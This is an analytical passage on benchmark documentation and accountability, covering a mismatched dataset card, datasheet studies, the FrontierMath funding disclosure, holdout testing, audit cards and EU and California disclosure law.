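In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the dataset card for the benchmark JF-ICR with its data and found that they did not match. JF-ICR consists of investors' questions to Japanese companies and the companies' answers. A model has to place each answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The card on Hugging Face gave the number of items as 94 in its summary, its table of splits (such as training and test items) and its discussion of limitations. On 28 April 2026, the site's data viewer and the downloaded file both showed 253 items. The edit history suggests that the makers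 replaced an earlier upload and never updated the card's text.

A score is more precise when it is based on more items. If a model gets 56% of 253 items right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 94 items, it would be about 10. A reader who trusted the card's figure of 94 would therefore think the score less precise than it was. The reader also couldn't tell whether a score published elsewhere was based on 94 items or 253, or whether the two scores were comparable.

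Chang and colleagues published a checksum, a code computed from a file's contents, for their 253 items, so another team can check whether its own copy has the same questions, answers and labels. If the checksums don't match, the team can't tell from them what differs. The difference may be trivial, since saving the same items with their fields in another order would change the checksum.

To find out what changed, the second team needs a versioned item list, which gives every item in each release an identifier and a checksum. Comparing the lists for two releases shows which items the makers added, removed or edited. If JF-ICR's original 94 items were all still there, the comparison would show 159 additions, and an evaluator could score a new model on just the 94 and compare the result with an old score.

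Neither tool corrects a card automatically. A file's checksum doesn't depend on what the card says, so somebody still has to count the items and compare the total with the card. Software could do this whenever the makers upload a new version. Chang and colleagues also recommend treating a score on any changed release as a new measurement, not an update of the old one.

The software environment can change in the same way. Evaluators often share it as a container image, a package with all the programs a test needs, and refer to it by a tag such as "latest". The owner can later attach that tag to a different image, so two teams that follow the same instructions a year apart may run different software. A digest, a checksum for the image, always refers to the same contents. None of the eight agent papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit included a digest.

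Even an accurate card and a matching checksum leave out things that affect a score. Chang and colleagues gave four models several versions of the instructions for JF-ICR, keeping the items and labels the same. When the instructions emphasised what polite Japanese formulas imply in practice, the models moved 27.5% of the items officially labelled as weak commitments into the neutral category. The versions also differed in length and examples, so the emphasis may not be the only cause, but someone who wants to reproduce a score needs the exact instructions.

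Careful people make such mistakes too. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results, while the main text gives 101,955. The abstract also mentions ten interviews, but the table of participants lists 12 people. Part of the appendix still says ten, so that number probably comes from an earlier draft, much like JF-ICR's 94. The 112 extra results are about 0.1% of the total and don't affect any conclusion. These examples show that documentation can go out of date unnoticed, but not how often it does, because nobody checked a sample of cards against their data.

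### What readers do with a datasheet

The best evidence on readers of documentation comes from an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Each engineer got the same task. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to look at a sample of face pictures and plan what to do, while thinking aloud.

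Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced sample of 171 pictures, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven of the engineers, picked at random, also got a datasheet, where they could read that the pictures came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people shown had not necessarily agreed to the pictures being published.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The groups were small, and if datasheets had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 22% of the time. An experiment would need roughly 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

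Other details make it more believable that the datasheet had an effect. Four of the seven first mentioned a problem while they were reading it. One engineer dismissed several sections as irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet, but an engineer without one considered the more drastic step of stopping the whole project. Boyd also classified the remarks herself, from recordings that showed who had a datasheet, so her expectations could have influenced the count.

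A much simpler intervention, asking questions, also worked. After the task, Boyd interviewed each engineer and eventually asked outright whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. Eight of the engineers without a datasheet had raised no problem during the task. Three of them named one in answer to earlier, more general questions, and the other five did so when Boyd asked outright. A single question may be enough to remind engineers of problems they already know about, such as unbalanced face data. But they can't learn new facts from it, such as whether the people in the pictures consented.

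Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet, which Boyd had not expected. Three set it aside because of its length but came back to it when they had questions. People at work may be less patient than study participants. One participant in Heger and colleagues' interviews complained that coworkers "glance at the wiki page" and then arrange a meeting to ask their questions.

A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One engineer in Boyd's study took its existence as a sign that someone had probably already discussed the concerns about the data. The engineer still read it critically, but a buyer in a hurry might not.

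Boyd's experiment was about ethical problems in training data, not conclusions drawn from benchmark scores, so it supports the second premise only indirectly. To test the premise directly, researchers could give a group of housing officers the vendor's brochure, give half of them the datasheet for the repairs test too, and ask each officer whether the system would be 90% accurate in July.

Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who use benchmarks for 30 to 45 minutes each, first about how they choose a benchmark and then about an example BenchmarkCard. Most said such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. Many wanted the card to include a sample question and answer, and a comparison with similar benchmarks.

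The interviews by Sokol and colleagues show only that users liked the cards' format, though the researchers conclude that their studies confirm the cards make benchmarks clearer and easier to compare. Participants didn't have to choose a benchmark or interpret a score, and there was no comparison group without cards, so the study can't show whether the cards lead to better decisions. One participant said the overview of the benchmark and its data would be enough to decide whether the benchmark was useful, but a reader who stops there won't see the limitations or the uses that the makers rule out.

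### What makers write when asked

Heger and colleagues studied the people who would have to fill in the forms. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company, gave them a 15-page document with all 51 datasheet questions, and interviewed them again after the practitioners had tried to answer the questions for a dataset they knew.

Many of the answers were too short to be much use. Asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available and how, several participants wrote only "Yes". Five answered the question about unsuitable uses with some version of "no". Many also used terms and tool names that only their own team would understand. They were thinking about what they needed to know rather than what a stranger would need.

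Their incentives help explain this. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Several thought the code that produces a dataset was its best documentation, partly because a separate text goes out of date. Code can show exactly which messages a program deleted, but it usually doesn't show why they were deleted.

The participants did think documentation could preserve what people know when they leave a team and save the remaining staff from answering the same questions repeatedly. One team had already started writing its own short datasheets after it developed a model with data whose origin nobody had recorded. A team member described that data as "very useful data, but it's useless".

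Heger and colleagues stress that their study isn't an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once, after the datasets had been created, which isn't how Gebru and colleagues intended the questions to be used. Ten of the 14 participants also chose datasets that grow continuously, which the questions weren't designed for, and only two were working on a dataset for people outside the company. Someone who publishes a benchmark for others to adopt has more reason than most of these participants to write documentation for outsiders.

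On the third premise, the interviews suggest that unwillingness to write documentation is at least as big an obstacle as inability. Participants could have answered many of the questions better, but they gave one-line answers because they expected little in return for the extra time.

### Whether software should write it

Many participants wanted software to do the documentation work. *Datasheets for Datasets* opposes this because writing the answers is supposed to make people reflect. Heger and colleagues accept that automation would conflict with this aim, and they did not simply recommend what the participants wanted.

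*Evaluation Cards* argues for automating documentation because filling in forms by hand repeats work people have already done for papers and model documentation, and few people have filled them in in the past. Its system compiles what makers have already published and shows what is missing, so a half-empty record can still be useful. On this view, documenting hundreds of benchmarks imperfectly is more useful than documenting a few thoughtfully.

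Moghadasi and Ghaderi favour automation for a different reason. Most of the information they found missing was available to the testing software during the test, such as its version, the model settings and the number of words processed. They wrote additions to two open-source programs, about 30 lines each, that save this information to a file after every run. Once a team has installed one, each further record takes almost no work, and no one has to remember to write it.

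The interviews only partly support the argument that filling in forms makes people reflect. Some participants said the questions made them think, including about other datasets. But many of the same group answered in a line or less, and most didn't connect the questions with possible harms until the interviewers prompted them. Filling in a form by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about the answers.

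Automatically generated cards can also be inaccurate. Sokol and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-4o-mini, to draft 100 cards from benchmark papers, and asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 authors who replied, ten said their card was correct or needed only minor changes. Sokol and colleagues say the authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy, but 40% is too low to support that description. The other 15 did not necessarily find serious errors, since some comments asked for more detail, but others corrected dataset sizes, data sources and how people had labelled the items. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

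How much a better model would help depends partly on the information it is given. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDDG*, had language models describe tables of data and report that the descriptions were accurate and made datasets easier to find with a search engine. But *Less Is More?* (2026) found that additional context about a dataset can make a model's description of it worse.

Omissions are harder to catch than errors. The tool behind *Evaluation Cards* checks whether the statements on a card are true, but not whether the card leaves out something important. A card for the repairs test could pass the check if it correctly stated that tenants wrote all 200 messages but didn't mention that they wrote them in January. Its limitations field would still count as complete if it listed only a less important limitation. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness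 score as proof of a good evaluation, so it gives no grades. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes scoring the quality of datasets against explicit criteria, which people or language models could apply. It would be harder to score well just by filling in fields, although a model applying the criteria can also be wrong.

The two sides mostly have different facts in mind. Nobody learns anything by counting 253 items by hand, and JF-ICR's card would have had the right number if software had filled it in. The same goes for checksums, dates and model settings. But only the makers can explain why they chose certain items or which conclusions they would reject. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* suggests having software prompt model developers to consider particular questions while they are still building, a compromise that would also work for datasets.

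For the repairs test, a program could fill in the number of messages, the dates of the first and last, and the share marked urgent. It could also prompt the firm to say whether the test is meant to represent the whole year, since all the dates fall in January. The firm would have to answer in its own words.

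## Who answers for a benchmark, and to whom

If the firm leaves that question blank, the program can't force the firm to answer. The argument's fourth premise is that a failed check has consequences only if an identifiable party must answer for it. Accountability requires a party that must explain, a body entitled to question that party, a standard of judgment, and consequences. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens called the party the "actor" and the body the "forum."

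A published datasheet supplies only the explanation. Suppose the firm truthfully writes that two clerks marked the 200 messages, and the housing office asks whether they worked independently. The firm doesn't have to reply. If it replies that the clerks discussed every message, there is no rule for deciding whether that is acceptable, and the firm faces no penalty even if everyone agrees that it isn't. The firm also published the datasheet voluntarily and could withdraw it at any time.

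A datasheet can make the other parts easier to supply. Readers can use its contact details to ask questions, and its list of unsuitable tasks as a standard that the makers accepted in advance.

Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google went further in a 2021 paper on accountability for datasets. They treat a dataset as infrastructure that other people depend on, and they borrow the stages of software development. Requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance each produce their own document. This helps someone assigning responsibility because the makers commit themselves early. If the firm's requirements call for a test that represents the whole year and its messages all date from January, a reader can judge the firm by its own standard. A datasheet written afterwards might only mention January. Managers inside a company can demand these documents and act on them, but it is much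 less clear who would do so for a benchmark that strangers download.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in models' training data. No model had solved more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's connection with the benchmark became public the same day, when Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". Earlier versions of the paper had not named OpenAI.

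The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see them. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, recounts what happened in January. One of Epoch's contractors complained in an online forum that mathematicians who had contributed problems knew nothing of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms:

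- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problem statements.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It had asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.
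- Nothing in the contract stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

The contract therefore explains why the November paper didn't name OpenAI, but not why many of the mathematicians didn't know that any AI company was involved, for which Epoch accepted the blame. Besiroglu also said Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open from the start.

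The set of 50 was meant to be a holdout set: items or answers that the developers of the tested models don't get. It wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu first described it as if it existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's result until it had independently tested o3 on the set.

### What the disclosure changed

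Before the disclosure, 25.2% appeared to be a score on a benchmark that an independent body had written and kept secret. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and run the test itself, and that it owned the questions and had most of the answers. The disclosure didn't change the number of problems o3 had solved, but it changed the evidence for one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, that the test items are independent of the system. Readers could no longer rely on secrecy to guarantee this and had to take OpenAI's word for it.

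The disclosure did not show that OpenAI had misused its access. Besiroglu said the company had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, and Glazer believed the score was genuine. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose its arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". OpenAI had not yet answered a similar question when Meyer published the story. Marcus was right that these facts affect what the score shows, but OpenAI's silence at that point is weak evidence of what it did.

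A promise not to train on a test also doesn't rule out other advantages. For example, a developer can run several versions of a model on the test and keep the best. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each with a true success rate of 25%. On 300 problems, chance typically moves a score by about 2.5 points, so the best of the ten would average about 29% if their errors were independent. One such choice could inflate a model's score by a few points, but could not explain a rise from 2% to 25%.

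In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had reported in December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, explains that this doesn't prove the December figure false, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed since. The gap does show that 25.2% was a poor guide to the product customers could buy. This is a more ordinary failing than cheating, and it probably matters more to most customers.

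Glazer had also argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its scores. The economist Paul Romer disagrees in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that Glazer was applying the norms of science, where researchers who lie about results lose their careers. In a market where one firm may win everything, Romer argues, a lie only has to last until the firm has an unbeatable lead. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3. That was too pessimistic, since Epoch tested the model within three months and published an unflattering result. However, Epoch's test did not meet Romer's condition that OpenAI must never have seen the problems.

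The case is a partial counterexample to the fourth premise. Readers had no evident right to demand an explanation, yet they got one, and Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. A failed check can therefore have consequences even when nobody is obliged to answer for it. But the consequences were uneven. Epoch's influence depends on people trusting its tests, so criticism gave it a strong reason to explain and reform, while OpenAI kept its ownership and access. Public pressure works best on parties that need their critics' good opinion, and the premise is more plausible for parties that don't.

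### FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch now states on its results page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* repeats this beside its chart and adds that OpenAI's models are among those tested. The disclosure was kept when another organisation republished the scores, whereas licence terms are often lost.

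Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states how many of the benchmark's problems and solutions OpenAI had access to in early 2026. The benchmark has four tiers of difficulty. Of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had every problem statement and 237 of the solutions. Of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest, it had the statements and solutions for 28 and neither for the other 20. Epoch reported separate scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on the rest.

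| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI's access had helped the model, the model should have scored higher in the left column. It did in Tiers 1–3 but scored much lower in Tier 4, and Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because the 95% range for the ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −4 to +25 points, which is consistent with both no advantage and a large one.

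The withheld problems may also simply be harder or easier than the others. An evaluator can allow for this by testing a model from a company that has seen none of the problems. If *s*<sub>a</sub> is a model's score on the problems OpenAI had solutions to, and *s*<sub>w</sub> its score on the withheld ones, then OpenAI's advantage is roughly

$$(s_a - s_w)_{\text{OpenAI's model}} - (s_a - s_w)_{\text{other model}}$$

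For example, if the other company's model scored 50% and 44%, differences in difficulty would explain 6 of the 10 points, leaving 4. This estimate would be noisier still because it adds the other model's sampling error, though averaging over many other models would reduce that error.

Romer objected that the holdout set was a sham because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve any problems whose statements it had. That objection still applies to the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, although it shows only that OpenAI could cheat, not that it has. It doesn't apply to the 20 problems in Tier 4 that OpenAI never received. But with only 20 problems, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 22 points.

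Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total. The GPT-5.4 Pro scores come from the old version, so they partly measure agreement with faulty problems or answers.

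### Open tests and secret tests

Models can learn a benchmark's items if its makers publish them, but outsiders can't find the mistakes if the items are hidden. Some of FrontierMath's errors probably lasted for a year and a half because so few people could see the items. An outside audit of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. But publishing items doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit.

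One compromise is for a benchmark's makers to publish most of the items for inspection and keep the rest secret, as a holdout set, to check for contamination. Withholding more items makes the check more precise but leaves outsiders less to inspect. The secret items also become more likely to leak as they are used. To test a model that runs on a company's own computers, an evaluator has to send the company the questions, and only the company's promises and privacy settings prevent it from keeping them.

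Another option is for a trusted third party to hold the items and run the tests. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes such a test of a Google system for mathematical research. Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers neither saw the problems nor watched the system work on them. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, a record at the time. Readers still have to trust Epoch and Google, but they no longer depend on Google's word alone.

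Blind testing doesn't fix errors in the answer key, and the following month Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The Google system also had no limit on how much text it could generate, while Epoch usually allows a model a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. The score is therefore not directly comparable with most others on the leaderboard. Google's researchers disclosed this difference, which readers could not have guessed from the words "tested by Epoch".

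Makers can also document a secret test thoroughly without releasing it. Epoch publishes its instructions to the models, the scoring rule, its software and 12 sample problems, which Our World in Data describes as mainly a way for researchers to inspect how the evaluations work. Outsiders can use this material to criticise the procedure, but they cannot check the quality of the other problems.

Limited access for an outside checker would have revealed more. Suppose a mathematician had signed a confidentiality agreement and picked 12 of the original problems at random. With errors in 42% of them, the probability of drawing at least one faulty problem was

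$$1 - (1 - 0.42)^{12} \approx 99.9\%$$

Finding the fault is harder, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. But a small random sample is enough to show that a benchmark is seriously flawed, provided the checker, not the maker, chooses it. The maker can also publish a checksum of the secret file, so that if the problems are released years later, anyone can confirm that they are the ones earlier models were tested on.

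In mathematics, some benchmark makers avoid the dilemma by asking questions that nobody has answered yet. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Every system gets the same software and budget of $300 per problem. In their first comparison of five systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

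Even this design doesn't rule out contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a solution may already exist in the literature, or may combine published results in a way that counts as legitimate research, and that it can be hard to tell which has happened. Secret problems have the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

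The approach also requires answers that a program can check without an answer key. No program can confirm that a tenant's message is urgent the way Lean confirms a proof, so the repairs test will always need a key based on someone's judgment.

Epoch AI has also changed its terms of access. It charges a fee for the programs that check solutions to the open-problems section of *FrontierMath*, and it commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively to one organisation. Developers still help pay for the test under this arrangement, but none can buy access that others are refused.

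### What an auditor should disclose

Handing a test to a third party moves the question of trust from the developer to the auditor. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that auditors report on themselves as well as on the system. An audit card covers six matters:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result obsolete
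- how they did it
- what access, time and computing they had
- who selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

To see how much of this auditors already report, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points per item. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports covered that last item at all, and they mostly described people hired to provide human scores for comparison rather than the auditors. No report stated when its findings would expire.

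Thirteen of the 20 reports came from the companies that built the models, whose conflict of interest is obvious without a disclosure. The other seven came from outside organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and all seven scored 0 for selection, payment and conflicts. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a 0 doesn't mean that the organisation had a conflict. Similarly, a report could get full marks for review by stating that it had no outside review and explaining why.

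An audit card for o3's December score would have shown that OpenAI ran the evaluation, had access to the problems and solutions, and paid for the benchmark. Readers would have had the main facts a month earlier. But Epoch had agreed not to name OpenAI without permission, and using a template would not have released it from that contract. Readers can still learn something from a card with the funding field left blank, because they can see that the information is missing and ask why.

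Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the information on a card is hard to verify, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Some of the ten experts they interviewed pointed out that outside auditors can access proprietary models only if developers allow it. An auditor who publishes an unwelcome finding may therefore worry about being refused next time. In Bovens's terms, the developer should be answering the auditor's questions but has power over the auditor.

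Rules could change that balance, but few address it. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process, and two required or recommended disclosures about auditors' access and resources.

### What the law requires

A law can require an explanation and give an authority the power to demand it. Three sets of rules in the EU and California concern the data behind AI systems, but they differ in whether they cover the data used to test those systems.

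| Rule | Who must act | Does it reach evaluation data? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, training-data summaries | Providers of general-purpose models | No | 2 August 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Yes, if the developer did the testing | 1 January 2026 |

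Article 10 comes closest to what the argument recommends. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers "training, validation and testing data sets" and requires providers to manage all three to suit the system's intended purpose. Among other things, they must address the data's origin, its labelling and cleaning, its gaps, and the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". That last requirement is close to a legal demand for construct validity. The data must also be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where people will use the system. If a high-risk system involves no training, these rules still apply to its test data.

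The data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the Commission's summary of the article leaves out. A test with six wrong labels in 200 would therefore not automatically break the rule.

The duty under Article 10 also falls on the company that provides the system, not on the people who made the benchmark. Suppose a vendor sells a police force software for finding suspects' faces, which would probably count as high-risk. The vendor could not easily rely on Labeled Faces in the Wild as its test data, because the benchmark doesn't reflect police use. If the vendor also tested the software on suitable data, it could comply with Article 10 and still put its Labeled Faces in the Wild score in its brochure. Documentation from the university researchers who made the benchmark might still become more valuable, since vendors would need it to meet their own duties.

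No vendor has to comply with these rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many uses of face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the EU's product laws.

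The postponement didn't affect general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This summary covers a benchmark only if it ended up in the training data, and even then the summary may not be detailed enough to show it. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers testing data, but providers keep it for regulators and don't have to publish it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter containing these duties has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article that provides for fines took effect a year later, so providers who failed to meet the duties during that year faced no fines under the Act.

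California's AB 2013 covers some evaluation data through its definition of training. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires a developer to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system, including a high-level summary of the datasets, before making the system available to Californians. In Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110*, training "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer". Read literally, this covers a benchmark that a company runs on its own model, but not one that only an outsider runs. OpenAI's use of FrontierMath to score a model would therefore count, while Epoch's blind test of the Google system would not. However, a high-level summary needn't name every benchmark, and the statute sets no penalty of its own.

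### Whether disclosure mandates help

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) criticises both the Californian law and the EU's training-data summaries, and observes that early disclosures are vague. OpenAI's statement under the Californian law lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe almost any large language model. A copyright holder can't tell from the statement whether a particular work is included. Orr borrows the term "transparency theater" for this kind of compliance.

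Orr's deeper objection is that more detail wouldn't be enough. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why somebody chose it, and people need the reasons to contest the choice. Datasets take shape through improvised decisions, which documentation written afterwards presents as a tidy sequence. A web crawler, for example, needs rules for which pages to collect first, and research on crawlers suggests that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. Describing the data only as "publicly available web data" leaves out these rules and their possible effects.

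The case for the mandates begins with their purpose. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the Californian bill was meant to help people compare competing systems and make up for a system's shortcomings. Plain facts can help a good deal with that, even without the reasons behind them. The housing office doesn't need to know why the firm chose January to see that the test is weak evidence about July. Learning that OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems was enough to change how people read a score, before anyone had explained why Epoch agreed to the terms. Orr's objection therefore applies more strongly to holding makers responsible for their choices than to the narrower aim of checking a claim.

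Unlike a voluntary datasheet, a mandate also creates a duty that a court can examine. The AI company xAI challenged the Californian law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. Orr reports that a federal court ruled against the company in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. The challenge suggests that xAI thinks the law could force it to reveal something, although it may be fighting partly on principle or to discourage stricter laws. The statements published so far may be vague because companies think they can get away with it, and regulators and courts have had little time to correct them.

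A narrower mandate would be more useful for benchmark scores. It could require any company that advertises a score to name the benchmark and version, say who ran the test and who paid for it, and disclose whether the company had access to the items or answers. None of this reveals how a model was built, so the trade-secret objection would be much weaker. The mandate wouldn't capture the reasons Orr wants, but it would have covered everything Epoch and OpenAI left out in December 2024.

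A buyer can get some of this without waiting for legislators. The housing office's contract could require the vendor to identify the test behind every figure in its brochure and to hand over the results for each message on request. The contract could also set a standard, such as catching 95% of urgent requests in a trial on the office's own mail, and let the office cancel if the system falls short. The firm that built the test isn't a party to this contract, but the vendor would lose money if it had relied on a misleading test, so it would have good reason to ask the firm why all the messages came from January.
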